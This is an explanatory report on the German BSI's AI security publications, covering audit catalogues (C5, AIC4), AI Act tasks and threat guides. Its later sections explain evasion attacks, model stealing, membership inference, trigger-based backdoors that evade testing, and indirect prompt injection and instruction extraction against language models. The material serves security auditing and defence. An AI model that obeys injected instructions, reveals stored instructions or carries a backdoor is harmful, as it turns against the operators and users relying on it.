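# The German BSI's publications on AI security: threat lists, audit criteria and generative AI risks

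## The BSI, its AI publications and the audit forms it uses

The Federal Office for Information Security (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, BSI) is Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, with its seat in Bonn. Since 2020 it has published a series of documents on the security of artificial intelligence: overviews of attacks, a risk assessment for companies and public authorities, whitepapers on testing, and catalogues of criteria that an auditor can apply to an AI system. The latest, a draft audit framework with the short name A5, dates from July 2026. Together they are an attempt to get from a named danger to a check that an outsider can carry out. How much a passed check proves is a harder matter, and it comes up with nearly every document. (The British Standards Institution shares the abbreviation and is a separate body.)

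### Mandate and AI centre

The BSI works under the BSI Act. A comprehensive revision of the act took effect on 6 December 2025, according to *Aktuelle Entwicklungen im Bereich Cybersicherheit* (2026), a client note from the law firm SZA. The EU directive NIS2 prompted the revision by raising cybersecurity duties for certain companies and for the federal administration. Euro Security's *BSI:NIS-2 implementation* (2025) explains that the BSI now supervises the companies covered by the directive and acts as chief information security officer of the federal administration.

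Parliament expanded the BSI's powers in autumn 2026. On 15 October, the Bundestag passed the German implementing law for the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation that sets mandatory security requirements for hardware and software products. Under that law, the BSI can test products, demand fixes, impose fines and have unsafe products taken off the market (Löw, 2026, *CRA-Gesetz*). Most of the regulation's duties start on 11 December 2027. In November, the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, approved a law on "active cyber defence". It gives the BSI and the federal police forces new tools, including the redirection of malicious traffic (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu*).

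The AI catalogues do not fall under these powers. In its FAQ on the first of them, AIC4, the BSI says that applying the criteria is voluntary (BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*). The catalogues can become a requirement when a customer demands an audit or another law refers to them.

Inside the agency, the Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence coordinates this work. The BSI set it up in 2019 to produce the test criteria, methods and tools that auditors would need, and to serve as the federal government's contact point on AI. On its overview page, BSI's *Artificial Intelligence*, the agency separates three questions:

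- Security for AI: how can someone attack an AI system, and how can its operator demonstrably protect it?
- Security with AI: how can AI improve defence? The BSI's own example is cryptography, where a BSI team using AI methods won the 2020 challenge of a leading conference on cryptographic hardware.
- Attacks that use AI: what new threats arise when attackers put AI into their tools, and which known attacks get better?

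Nearly all the criteria fall under the first question. The paper on generative AI also partly concerns the last question, because the same language model can be attacked or used for phishing.

### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over

The BSI says a separate set of criteria is needed because standards for conventional IT do not transfer directly to modern AI systems, which have a different structure.

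A programmer writes an ordinary program from a specification. If the program must reject passwords shorter than twelve characters, a tester can try passwords of eleven and twelve characters, then read the line of code that compares the lengths to work out how the program handles every other length. If a test fails, a programmer corrects that line.

A neural network that recognises traffic signs has no such line. Its developers show it many labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the outputs mostly match the labels. The photographs replace much of the specification, and nobody can tell from the weights what the network will do with a new picture. Testers can only try a sample, because a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which gives about 10^7398 possible images. The sample is weaker evidence about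 the remaining pictures than in the password case, because the network can give different labels to two pictures that look alike to a person. When a test fails, there is also no line to correct, so the developers retrain the network, which can change its behaviour on pictures that worked before.

Unlike ordinary software, an AI system can also be attacked through its training data. Someone who can alter the training photographs can alter the finished system without touching its code.

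Much of conventional security, such as patching servers and controlling access to training data, still applies to AI systems. The BSI therefore built its first AI catalogue as an extension of an existing cloud catalogue.

### From a threat to evidence

Six terms recur in these documents, and an invented example shows how they differ. A road authority rents a cloud service that reads speed limits from photographs and adds them to a digital map.

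A *threat* is something that could go wrong, by accident or because someone causes it. For example, dirt or a sticker could cover part of a sign, so that the service reads 80 where the sign shows 30. A *risk* is the threat together with an estimate of how likely it is and how much harm it would do in a particular use. The same threat would do little harm in an inventory of road furniture but serious harm in a map that feeds a car's speed assistant.

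If the risk is too high to accept, someone writes a *criterion*, a statement of what must be true of a system or its provider that an assessor can judge. Here it could be "Before each release, the provider tests the service on partly covered signs and releases it only if it reaches a defined accuracy." The provider meets the criterion with a *control*, a measure or procedure such as blocking the release of any version below 95% accuracy. The control needs a *metric*, a defined calculation that yields a number, such as the share of correct readings on 1,000 photographs in which a grey patch hides a tenth of the sign. The *evidence* is whatever the assessor can examine, such as a dated test log with 962 correct readings out of 1,000 and the record of who approved the release.

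Each of these steps leaves something out. The metric covers only one grey patch of one size, although the threat included dirt and stickers of any kind. It also does not cover stickers that an attacker designs to mislead the network. The 96.2% has a sampling error of about 1.2 percentage points either way (at 95% confidence, if the photographs are a random sample), so the true rate could be almost exactly at the threshold. The criterion as written also lets the provider choose the threshold, so an auditor could find the criterion fully met at 60%.

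### How a C5 audit works

The BSI's usual method for showing that a criterion is met comes from cloud computing. Its Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5) sets minimum security requirements for cloud services and is written for professional providers, their auditors and their customers. The BSI first published C5 in 2016, according to its *Cloud computing C5 criteria catalogue*.

Auditors examine a provider against C5 under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance engagements other than audits of historical financial information. In the usual form of the audit, the provider first writes a system description that lists the services covered, where they run, the subcontractors involved, the controls in place and what customers must do themselves. Management adds a written statement that the description is accurate and that the controls meet the criteria. An independent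 auditor then tests that statement by interviewing staff, inspecting documents and settings, watching procedures and repeating some of them. The audit firm Rödl & Partner's *BSI C5* describes the aim as finding out whether the provider has implemented the measures and whether they are effective. The auditor gives an opinion in a report. The audit covers only what is in the system description, so the report offers no assurance about a model that the provider left out.

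Reports come in two types. Cyber Compliance Watch, a compliance website, describes Type 1 as an attestation for a specific date and Type 2 as one for a sustained period. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges the design of the provider's procedures. For the map service, the auditor would confirm that a procedure to block releases scoring below 95% existed on a given date, such as 30 June. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also selects releases from the whole period and checks that the provider tested each one and held back those that failed. A provider whose engineers skip a well-designed procedure under deadline pressure can pass a Type 1 audit but should fail a Type 2 audit. Neither type requires the auditor to assess whether a grey patch was a sensible substitute for an attacker, unless a criterion calls for it.

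Since 1 July 2025, § 393 of Book V of the German Social Code has required cloud services in healthcare to have a Type 2 attestation, the stronger form (Rödl & Partner, 2025).

People often call such a report a certificate, and heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* uses the term "Type 2 certification". A certification body decides whether an applicant meets a standard and issues a document others can rely on without seeing the file, but an audit report describes what the auditor examined, how, and with what result, including any deviations, and leaves the decision to the reader. The BSI says there is no certification procedure for AIC4, whose audits follow the C5 pattern. The agency does not select the auditors, and it neither receives nor evaluates their reports. Customers must judge for themselves whether the level of security suits their use, and they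 bear the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all measures. The BSI advises them to request reports at the start and then regularly, for instance once a year.

### The current version of C5

C5:2026 is replacing C5:2020, which the BSI finished in January 2020 (BSI's *Current Version C5:2020*). The BSI published C5:2026 on 7 April 2026 as a non-binding catalogue, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. The audit firm KPMG counts 168 criteria in the new edition, up from 121. The number of key management criteria grew from two to fourteen.

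In linking criteria to evidence, the new structure matters more than the number of criteria. The BSI has divided the criteria into sub-criteria so that a provider can match each control to a narrower requirement. The report must show in detail which requirements the provider met, how it met them, and how it dealt with deviations. The basic criteria remain the minimum. Additional criteria are voluntary and either tighten a basic requirement or cover a related area. At publication, heise online reported that a machine-readable edition was to follow.

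Sources differ on when C5:2026 becomes binding. KPMG says it is binding for assessment periods from 1 June 2027, while Digital Policy Alert says it applies to audit engagements that begin on or after that date. A Type 2 audit that begins in July 2027 and covers the preceding months would therefore have to use the new criteria under Digital Policy Alert's reading, but not under KPMG's. On either reading, C5:2020 is still usable in December 2026, and providers may adopt the new edition early. The summaries of C5:2026 by KPMG and heise online list containers, encryption and patch management among the changes, but no criteria for the behaviour of a trained model, so the new edition does not replace an AI catalogue.

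### The AI Act and the German division of tasks

These audits are voluntary, whereas the AI Act is a binding European Union regulation. It bans some practices, sets transparency duties for others, and places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those for biometric identification, recruitment or the safety of certain products. Providers of such systems must run a risk management process, govern their training data, document the system, keep logs, inform the organisations that use it and make human oversight possible. Article 15 also sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph requires providers to guard, where appropriate, against attacks that include the manipulation of training data and inputs.

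Those duties do not yet apply. The German government's bill for the implementing law, the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, still gave the original general date of 2 August 2026. The EU's amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product law already regulates. The National Law Review reported the change that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

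The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications, energy and other networks, is the main authority in Germany. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that the implementing law, KI-MIG, took effect on 29 July 2026 and made it the market surveillance authority, single point of contact and complaints office. Other bodies remain responsible for their own fields, such as the financial supervisor BaFin for AI in regulated financial business.

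The BSI's part is narrower and more technical. The full text, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), contains these tasks:

- For biometric high-risk systems, the BSI is the notifying authority (§ 3). It authorises the independent bodies that assess such systems and reports them to the European Commission. The national accreditation body, DAkkS, evaluates and monitors those bodies.
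- When the BSI suspects that a high-risk system falls short of the cybersecurity requirements, it informs the competent market surveillance authority, which then examines whether to act (§ 10).
- The BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur jointly write the specifications for testing those requirements. For financial firms, BaFin writes its own in agreement with both.
- The BSI contributes to European guidelines and standards on Article 15(5).

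The statute assigns these tasks to the BSI until Germany names a market surveillance authority under the Cyber Resilience Act, and to that authority afterwards. The Bundestag chose the BSI for that role in October, so the tasks fall to the BSI either way. § 3 limits the BSI's role as notifying authority to biometrics and leaves regulated products to their existing authorities. *The German AI Act Implementing Law*, a commentary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, instead describes the BSI as notifying authority for high-risk systems generally.

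Once the Cyber Resilience Act's duties apply, the BSI can have an insecure router withdrawn, but under KI-MIG it has to pass a suspicion about an AI system to another body. It will probably have more influence through the joint test specifications, because inspectors will need a definition of adequate protection against manipulated inputs. § 10 does not name an existing catalogue as the basis for these specifications.

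### The documents by date

| Date | Document | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | C5, first edition | Criteria for cloud services |
| July 2020 | BSI article in *Frontiers in Big Data* | Fundamental issues of IT security for AI |
| February 2021 | AIC4 | Criteria for AI cloud services |
| 2021 and 2022 | *Towards Auditable AI Systems* | Two whitepapers on whether and how AI can be audited |
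| 2023 | *AI Security Concerns in a Nutshell* | Developer guide to attacks and defences |
| 2023, later editions since | *Generative AI Models* | Risks and countermeasures for companies and authorities |
| 2025 | *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* | Limits of explanations in assessments |
| 2025 | QUAIDAL | Quality criteria and metrics for training data |
| April 2026 | C5:2026 | Revised criteria for cloud services |
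| July 2026 | A5, draft | Framework for auditing AI systems |

The BSI's AI publications also include a study of robustness tests for traffic-sign recognition and test catalogues for the financial sector and the federal administration. The catalogues came after AIC4 and before A5.

The BSI published its first AI criteria, AIC4, in 2021, about two years before its developer guide to attacks, so the order of publication differs from the order in the road-sign example. The 2020 article shows that the agency's specialists already knew about the attacks, and AIC4 requires providers to consider them. But AIC4 could not refer to a list that the BSI had not yet published. The BSI also wrote the criteria for image classifiers and conventional language processing, before chatbots became office tools. Readers who want to trace an attack from the guide to a criterion in AIC4 therefore have to make the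 connection themselves.

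## AI Security Concerns in a Nutshell: attacks on machine-learning models

The BSI published *AI security concerns in a nutshell* on 14 April 2023, too late for AIC4 to refer to it. The guide introduces developers to the attacks on machine-learning systems that the BSI considers most relevant, and to possible defences. The BSI describes it as a first introduction and does not claim that it is comprehensive. According to the BSI's overview page, the guide aims to make developers aware of possible weaknesses in AI applications.

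The guide opens with ordinary IT security measures, which *Hiding a tank in plain sight*, a summary on a consultant's blog, lists as network security, access controls, updates, documentation of the development steps, and log files that can reveal the pattern of an attack. It then covers three classes of attack: evasion, information extraction, and poisoning with backdoors. According to the news site Cyber Daily, the BSI also warns that even without an attacker, a model may learn spurious correlations from faulty or insufficient data, so developers should try to understand its decisions before they deploy it. For example, if most of the 30 signs in the training photographs stand in front of houses, a sign classifier could learn to look for houses.

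### Evasion attacks

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. The attack takes place while the model is in operation and doesn't change the model itself. *Hiding a tank in plain sight* shows the effect on handwritten digits. A model first recognises them with 100% confidence. After the attacker adds a faint pattern that looks like meaningless noise to a person, the model mistakes a "1" and a "2" for other digits, with more than 60% confidence. The attack works because the model reacts to something that people overlook or ignore. Cyber Daily wrongly describes the reverse, a change that people may see but the AI cannot perceive.

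An attacker who knows the model's structure and weights (a "white-box" attack) can calculate which changes to an input will have the most effect. An attacker who can see only the outputs (a "black-box" attack) has to send many trial inputs, or build a similar model and hope that a change that fools the copy also fools the original.

The attacker must also control at least part of the input. An attacker who uploads a photograph to the map service can change every pixel, while one at the roadside can change only the sign, and that change must still work from different distances and in different light.

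Reusing models makes attacks easier. In transfer learning, developers take a large existing model, the "teacher", and retrain part of it for their own task to produce a "student". An attack on the teacher may carry over to the student. If the teacher is public, an attacker can study most of the student's weights without access to the student.

### Why small changes add up

A simple linear model shows why evasion works. Suppose the sign reader multiplies each of 1,000 brightness values by a weight and adds up the results:

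score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

Each brightness value lies between 0 and 1, and each weight is either 0.01 or -0.01. The model outputs "30" if the score is above zero and "80" if below. One photograph scores 0.6, so the model correctly outputs "30".

The attacker now lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, but all 1,000 changes together lower it by 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0. The score drops from 0.6 to −0.4 and the model outputs 80, although no input has changed by more than a tenth of its range.

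Random noise of the same size moves the score far less, because the changes that raise it and those that lower it mostly cancel out. The score typically moves by √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03, and would have to move about 19 times as far to reverse the reading. A model can therefore pass a test with random noise and still fail against an attacker who makes changes of the same size.

If all weights are equally large, the attacker's advantage over random noise is the square root of the number of inputs. It is about 32 for 1,000 inputs and 55 for the 3,072 values of a small colour image, but only 4.5 for 20 inputs. Many commercial models do not process images. *Towards More Practical Threat Models* (2023), which compares academic assumptions about attackers with practical use, reports that datasets in practice often have fewer features than those in security research. Results from image recognition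 may therefore overstate how well tiny changes work on, say, a credit model with 20 inputs. An attacker there may not need tiny changes, though, because a false income figure does not have to look like the true one.

For many inputs, small enough changes affect a neural network's output almost linearly, even though the network as a whole is nonlinear. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate how strongly the output responds to a change in each input value.

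### Defences against evasion

The main defence in the guide is adversarial retraining. Developers create manipulated inputs, label them correctly and train the model on them. This mainly protects against changes of the kind and size that the developers used. A larger change, or a different kind such as a rotation, may still succeed. *Hiding a tank in plain sight* therefore goes too far in claiming that retraining makes the attack useless, and the same article goes on to describe a cat-and-mouse game.

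The linear example also shows why retraining often lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. A model that has to withstand changes of 0.1 does better if it relies on a few strong inputs. With ten weights of 0.1 and all others at zero, the attacker can move the score by only 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1, but the model ignores the other 990 inputs, including any that helped it to read ordinary signs. Retraining also takes much more computing time, because the developers have to generate new attacks throughout the training.

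Another defence is to run several models with different architectures, since one change is less likely to fool all of them. The operator has to pay for the extra models and needs a rule for when they disagree. Models trained on similar data also tend to make similar mistakes, so using different architectures does not make their results independent.

Developers can also clean the inputs or put a detector in front of the model to reject suspicious ones. The Lamarr Institute's *Defense game* says these approaches are very specific to their context and many do not generalise well. Very small changes are the hardest to detect because the altered inputs are almost indistinguishable from natural ones.

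### Information extraction attacks

Here the attacker wants to learn something from the model. The usual method is to send queries to the finished model and analyse its answers, so the attacker needs neither its weights nor its training data. (Cyber Daily writes that all the attacks in the guide rely on some access to the dataset. For an attack through a public interface, an ordinary user account can be enough.)

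In **model stealing**, the attacker collects many inputs with the model's answers and trains a copy on them. The owner loses the exclusive use of an expensive product, and the attacker gains a white-box copy for preparing evasion attacks. The recommended defence is to limit the output and make it less precise. If the map service returns "30" instead of "30, with 87.31% confidence", each query reveals less about the model, but honest customers can no longer pick out the uncertain readings for a person to check.

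Coarser answers make an attack harder but do not rule it out. The BSI's longer study *Security of AI-Systems* (2022) points out that an attacker may still be able to estimate the decision process well enough. The urgency of the problem depends partly on how many queries an attack needs. According to *Towards More Practical Threat Models*, research on model stealing and black-box evasion assumes an impractically large number. A cap on queries could therefore stop a good part of the published attacks with little effort, as long as the attacker cannot open more accounts.

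In a **membership inference** attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a certain record was in the training data. This is possible because a model is often more confident about examples it has already seen. The attack can do harm when the dataset is sensitive. For example, membership in a dataset of psychiatric patients reveals a diagnosis. The defence is to avoid overfitting by training the model to learn general patterns rather than memorise individual examples. Developers can partly check for overfitting by comparing accuracy on training data and on new data, but some individuals may still be exposed even if the average gap is small.

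A test that reports only average accuracy across members and non-members of the training data can rank the more harmful of two membership inference attacks as the weaker one. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 records, of which 100 were in the training data. Attack A flags 60% of those 100 and 40% of the rest. It is right about 60% of the time in both groups, but only 60 of its 4,020 flags are correct. Attack B flags ten of the 100 and no other records. Its average accuracy over the two groups is only 55%, but it exposes ten people with certainty.

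In attribute inference, an attacker combines public information about a person with the model's answers to work out a private detail, such as an address. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs features of a person or class, such as a face from a face recognition model. *Hiding a tank in plain sight* names differential privacy as a possible defence.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single record can influence the result of training. In its basic form, it applies to any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and to any set S of possible results of the training procedure M:

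P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Developers achieve differential privacy by adding random noise, usually during training. Lowering the privacy parameter ε reduces how much anyone can learn about one record, but tends to make the model less accurate. At ε = 1, adding or removing a person can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 8, the factor is almost 3,000, and the formal guarantee is very weak. A developer could truthfully claim to use differential privacy in either case, so a usable criterion would have to set a maximum ε.

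### Poisoning and backdoors

A poisoning attack happens while the developers are collecting data or training the model. The attacker must control some of the training examples or their labels, or a model that the developers will reuse, but often does not need to know the final weights. In the simplest version, the attacker mislabels some examples so that the model performs worse or makes a particular mistake.

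A backdoor affects only inputs that contain a particular mark, called the trigger. The attacker adds this mark to some training examples and gives them all a false label, which the model learns to associate with the mark. The BSI's example is a yellow sticky note on an image. The model works normally on images without the note, which makes the manipulation difficult to detect in testing. A clean model and one with a backdoor could both classify 99% of 10,000 ordinary test photographs correctly. To find the difference, the tester would have to include the trigger, and only the attacker knows what it looks like.

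The blog's title comes from a military example. Someone publishes an excellent image model with a backdoor, other armed forces adopt it, and their systems classify any tank with the right sticker as a tree. This can happen even if the users protected their own training data perfectly, because the backdoor was already in the model when they downloaded it.

The guide's first defence is to use data from trusted sources and check it regularly, which can be laborious. According to the BSI's 2022 study, developers use public datasets and ready-made models because collecting data and training large models take so much effort.

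Spot checks take less work, but they can easily miss a small manipulation. If 1,000 of a million photographs are poisoned, an inspector who looks at 500 random ones has only a 39% chance of seeing any of them. For a 95% chance, the inspector would have to look at about 3,000, and would still have to recognise the manipulation.

For models from doubtful sources, *Hiding a tank in plain sight* describes two technical measures:

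- In network pruning, developers remove neurons that are inactive on normal inputs, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. They need clean data to find those neurons, and removing too many lowers accuracy. An attacker can also build the backdoor into neurons that the model uses for ordinary inputs.
- An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then tries to restore it. If it has learned from normal data, it restores unusual inputs badly, and the operator can flag them. But a small trigger may cause only a small error, while a harmless photograph taken in fog may cause a large one.

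### The 2020 article and project 464

Two earlier works cover these attacks in more detail. In one, published in *Frontiers in Big Data* in July 2020, the BSI specialists Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel reviewed research on attacks against "connectionist" AI, meaning trained systems such as neural networks. The article concentrates on integrity, one of the three goals of IT security alongside confidentiality and availability. It therefore focuses on evasion and poisoning, since theft of information from a model mostly affects confidentiality.

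The article looks for weaknesses at each stage of an AI system's life, from planning and data collection through training and evaluation to operation. The three specialists conclude that attackers who adapt to a defence may get around any single AI-specific measure published by then. They advise combining measures at several levels, including the surrounding IT and the hardware. Without this conclusion, a developer could easily misread the guide's list of defences and pick one for each attack, an approach the BSI's own staff had already judged insufficient.

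Project 464, "Security of AI-Systems: Fundamentals", produced three studies. BSI's *Project P464* describes them as a basis for the agency's consulting work and for developing criteria to evaluate AI systems. The study on adversarial deep learning, which the BSI dates to 15 August 2022, is the closest to the guide. Experts from the BSI, two Fraunhofer institutes and the testing company TÜViT wrote its recommendations. They also surveyed the literature at length and ran their own experiments, including tests of whether robustness against evasion and robustness against poisoning depend on each other.

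Another study deals with data and models from external sources. The BSI explains that security problems arise particularly when several parties share these resources, as in transfer learning. The remaining study covers symbolic AI, which developers design directly, and hybrids that combine it with other methods.

The study on adversarial deep learning also helps developers judge how exposed a system is. These are some of the conditions it lists:

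| Aspect | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of training data | Well-established datasets | Self-created datasets | Datasets of unknown origin |
| Inputs in operation | Local, such as a fixed dataset | Separated from networks, such as a camera system | External queries, for example from the internet |
| Autonomy | Recommendation to a human expert | Decision that an expert observes | Autonomous decision |
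| Output | Only the system's decision | Rounded model output | Full model output |
| Queries | One | Limited number | Unlimited |
| Origin of the model | Trained locally, own architecture | Retrained locally, public architecture | Publicly available model |

This table is more useful for planning a test than a list of attacks, because a developer can compare a real system with it. The map service accepts photographs from the internet, so its inputs fall into the high-risk column. But the levels have no numerical boundaries, so a limit of 100 queries a day and one of ten million would both count as a "limited number". The experts also warn that the aspects influence each other, so nobody should simply add up the columns.

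"AI Security Concerns in a Nutshell" acknowledges that it concentrates on image models and on digital attacks, not on printed patterns or objects. It covers only deliberate attacks and assumes that ordinary IT security is in place. It considers only the defences that existed at the time and advises readers to keep reassessing them, since new attacks may defeat the recommended measures.

### What has happened to the defences since

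The warning was justified, especially for backdoors. By 2025, methods for detecting backdoors in language models had reached high accuracy on standard benchmarks. Some try to reconstruct the trigger from the model, while others use a second model trained to tell clean models from manipulated ones. Experiments in 2025 showed that the success of both approaches depends heavily on how intensively the attacker trained the model on the poisoned data. The attacker chooses that intensity, so a method that does well on benchmarks may miss a real backdoor.

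Many defences are also based on the assumption that a trigger always leads to the same wrong label. Newer attacks assign different false labels to different kinds of input, and leading defences perform poorly against them. In the road-sign case, a sticker might make the model read a 30 sign as an 80 and a stop sign as a priority sign. A detector that searches for a single wrong label could miss this. The pruning and autoencoder methods in the blog's summary also depend on assumptions about how a backdoor behaves, though these results do not directly measure their performance.

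German research funding is moving in the same direction. The Cyberagentur, which funds cybersecurity research for the federal government, first funded three consortia to work on securing the data behind AI models. The next phase of its programme focuses on protecting the training process against attacks such as data manipulation.

The BSI has also published a separate paper on evasion attacks against large language models, *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice*. It is for developers and IT managers, according to Paganini (2025) in *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*. It covers attacks such as indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in websites or emails. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* reports the agency's warning that even leading providers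 struggle to defend against these attacks. Adversarial retraining is harder to apply to language models because developers cannot describe the possible attacks as a maximum change per pixel. The BSI's countermeasures combine technical filters, careful prompt design and organisational measures.

### What the guide lacks as a test

The guide sets no measurable thresholds for the defences it recommends. It recommends adversarial retraining but does not specify what accuracy the retrained model must reach, or what type or strength of attack to use when measuring it. It also advises developers to make outputs less precise and avoid overfitting, but does not say how precise outputs may be or how large a gap between training and test results is acceptable. Two developers could therefore follow the same advice and end up with very different levels of protection, as with the road-sign criterion that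 left the threshold to the provider.

The BSI recommends documentation and log files as part of normal IT security, but it does not specify what a developer must record to prove that a defence works. To check that retraining works, an outsider would need at least the model version, the attack settings, the test images and the results. The guide also does not say who should assess the defence. It addresses developers, who would have to judge their own work, whereas the BSI lists auditors among the users of AIC4.

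The agency could fill these gaps for a single case. Less than two months after the guide appeared, *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023) presented a trial audit of a traffic-sign classifier. To pass, the classifier had to achieve more than 90% accuracy under a specified evasion attack. It read 552 of 2,580 signs correctly (21.40%) and failed. The underlying requirement was only that performance stay within "the allowed worst-case error", so someone had to choose the attack and the 90% threshold before the audit could produce a pass or fail.

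## The risk assessment of generative AI for industry and authorities

The BSI's developer guide concentrates on image models. On 3 May 2023, nineteen days after publishing it, the agency released *Große KI-Sprachmodelle* ("Large AI Language Models"), a risk assessment of the models behind chatbots, written for companies and authorities. In later editions, Alt, Ibisch and colleagues extended the assessment to image and video generators (*Generative AI Models*, 2024).

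A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large collection of text. It receives an input, called the prompt, calculates which word or part of a word is likely to come next, adds it and repeats the calculation. This method lets the same model summarise a letter, translate it or write a computer program. Such a model is much harder to test than the map service, because a summary can be wrong in many more ways than a speed limit, and the same prompt can produce a different summary the next time.

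### The three versions

| Version | English edition | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15 May 2023 | First release |
| 1.1 | 4 April 2024 | All countermeasures in one chapter, a table that links them to the risks, life-cycle diagrams, updated research |
| 2.0 | 17 January 2025 | Image and video generators added, risks reordered and partly merged |

The German editions came out slightly earlier. Version 1.1, BSI's *Generative KI-Modelle* (2024), is dated 27 March 2024. It covered only language models, although Alt and colleagues had already announced that they would gradually expand it. Version 2.0 is the newest edition. Its download page, BSI's *Generative AI Models* (2025), lists audio generators as a possible next addition.

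Versions 1.1 and 2.0 each list 28 risks, but for version 2.0 the BSI merged two pairs of risks, added two new ones and changed most of the numbers. Indirect prompt injection, for example, moved from R25 to R28, and R25 is now the extraction of communication data and stored information. If an authority wrote "R25: accepted" in its risk register in 2024, a colleague who checks the entry against the current edition will misidentify the accepted risk. The BSI provides a conversion table.

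One of the mergers makes the document harder to use. Version 1.1 had a separate risk for the tendency of language models to treat any text as an instruction, which makes prompt injection possible. Version 2.0 covers this weakness under R3, "Incorrect Response to Inputs", together with spelling mistakes and foreign words, so someone who reads only the headings will miss it.

Three weeks after the first German version, the Bundestag's digital committee held a hearing on generative AI. In its written answers, the BSI (2023) gave a short version of the risk list, which already included indirect prompt injection, and recommended a systematic risk analysis for each use. It also said that there were still no suitable test criteria, methods or tools for proving that an AI system meets its requirements.

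The committee also asked about an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in developing models more powerful than GPT-4. The BSI did not support the pause, because nobody could effectively check whether developers complied. It wanted to keep such models out of critical areas unless they had passed effective tests. But the BSI said that many of the tools for those tests did not yet exist, so this condition would have been hard to meet in 2023.

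### How risks and countermeasures fit together

The BSI groups the risks by origin:

| Group | Risks | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Proper use | R1–R9 | Something goes wrong although the user means no harm |
| Misuse | R10–R16 | Someone uses a working model for a harmful purpose |
| Poisoning attacks | R17–R21 | An attacker manipulates data, a model or a connected component |
| Privacy attacks | R22–R25 | An attacker extracts data or copies the model |
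| Evasion attacks | R26–R28 | An attacker uses a manipulated input to change the output |

The BSI lists 20 countermeasures, M1 to M20, and marks each with letters for who can act: developers (D), operators (O) or users (U). Fourteen are for developers, thirteen for operators and nine for users, and many are for more than one group. The BSI defines developers broadly, to include anyone who configures a model for a particular use, for instance by writing standing instructions for a chatbot. An authority that buys a finished model may therefore have to read the developer measures too.

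The authority still cannot carry out some of those measures itself. Only the company that trained the model can check the training data (M6) or record where they came from (M4). The BSI acknowledges that the division of work depends on the operating model and the contracts. The authority can, however, ask the questions that M1 lists for choosing a model and its operator. These questions cover the origin of the training data, the tests and benchmarks used, the security precautions and the remaining risks.

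The wording also shows how strongly the BSI recommends each measure. "Should" means the BSI strongly advises the measure or a comparable one, and "can" means the measure is an optional addition. For example, operators and users *should* limit the rights of an LLM application and *can* log what it does.

A cross-reference table shows which measures reduce the likelihood or the damage of which risks. It links the choice of model and its operator to 27 of the 28 risks, and testing to 25. Diagrams place the risks and measures in a life cycle, from planning and data collection through development, training and validation to operation. The BSI warns that the stages may differ in a real project and that some links in the table are open to interpretation.

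The document describes a small risk analysis that BSI staff carried out before using a language model to help translate it into English. They considered two risks. Confidentiality was not a concern because the text was going to be public anyway. To deal with invented or incorrect content, they proofread the translation before publication.

### Risks in proper use and misuse

Several risks in proper use come from how the models work. A model invents facts and sources when it has no correct answer (R4), and its fluent language leads users to trust it too much, which the BSI calls automation bias (R8). Nobody can fully trace why a model gave a particular answer (R7). Future models may deteriorate if they are trained on too much text generated by earlier models (R9).

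Other risks come from the company that runs the model. Few organisations have the hardware for a large model, so they depend on a provider to keep it available and secure (R1). The provider may be able to read what they enter and use it for further training (R2).

The BSI does not count misuse as an attack on AI, because the model does what its developers built it to do. Many misuse risks also affect organisations that don't use AI. A town hall that forbids its staff to use chatbots will still receive phishing emails that a chatbot wrote in fluent German (R11).

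Language models sometimes recommend program packages that do not exist, which puts software developers at risk (R15). If a model often invents the same name, an attacker can publish a harmful package under that name and wait for someone to follow the recommendation. If an application automatically runs code from a model, an attacker may get the model to write code that damages the system or reveals its data (R16).

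The BSI's assessment of malware (R14) dates from January 2025 and needs an update. The BSI saw no evidence then that language models had noticeably increased the amount of malware, and it believed that generative AI could hardly make up for an attacker's lack of expertise. Models have become much better at programming since, so this assessment needs checking before it is reused in a new risk analysis.

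### Attacks on generative models

Poisoning and information extraction also appear in the developer guide, but generative models can be attacked in additional ways. Many applications use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for suitable passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. An attacker who can place a document in that collection can influence the answers without changing the training data (R18). Some developers also train models on people's ratings of answers, and attackers who submit enough false ratings can shift a model's behaviour (R20).

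The same document collection can leak. To make texts searchable, the software converts each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content. An attacker who steals a database of embeddings can train a model to reconstruct the original texts, given enough pairs of texts and embeddings (R23). Attackers may also try to get the model to reveal its standing instructions, other people's conversations or stored documents (R25).

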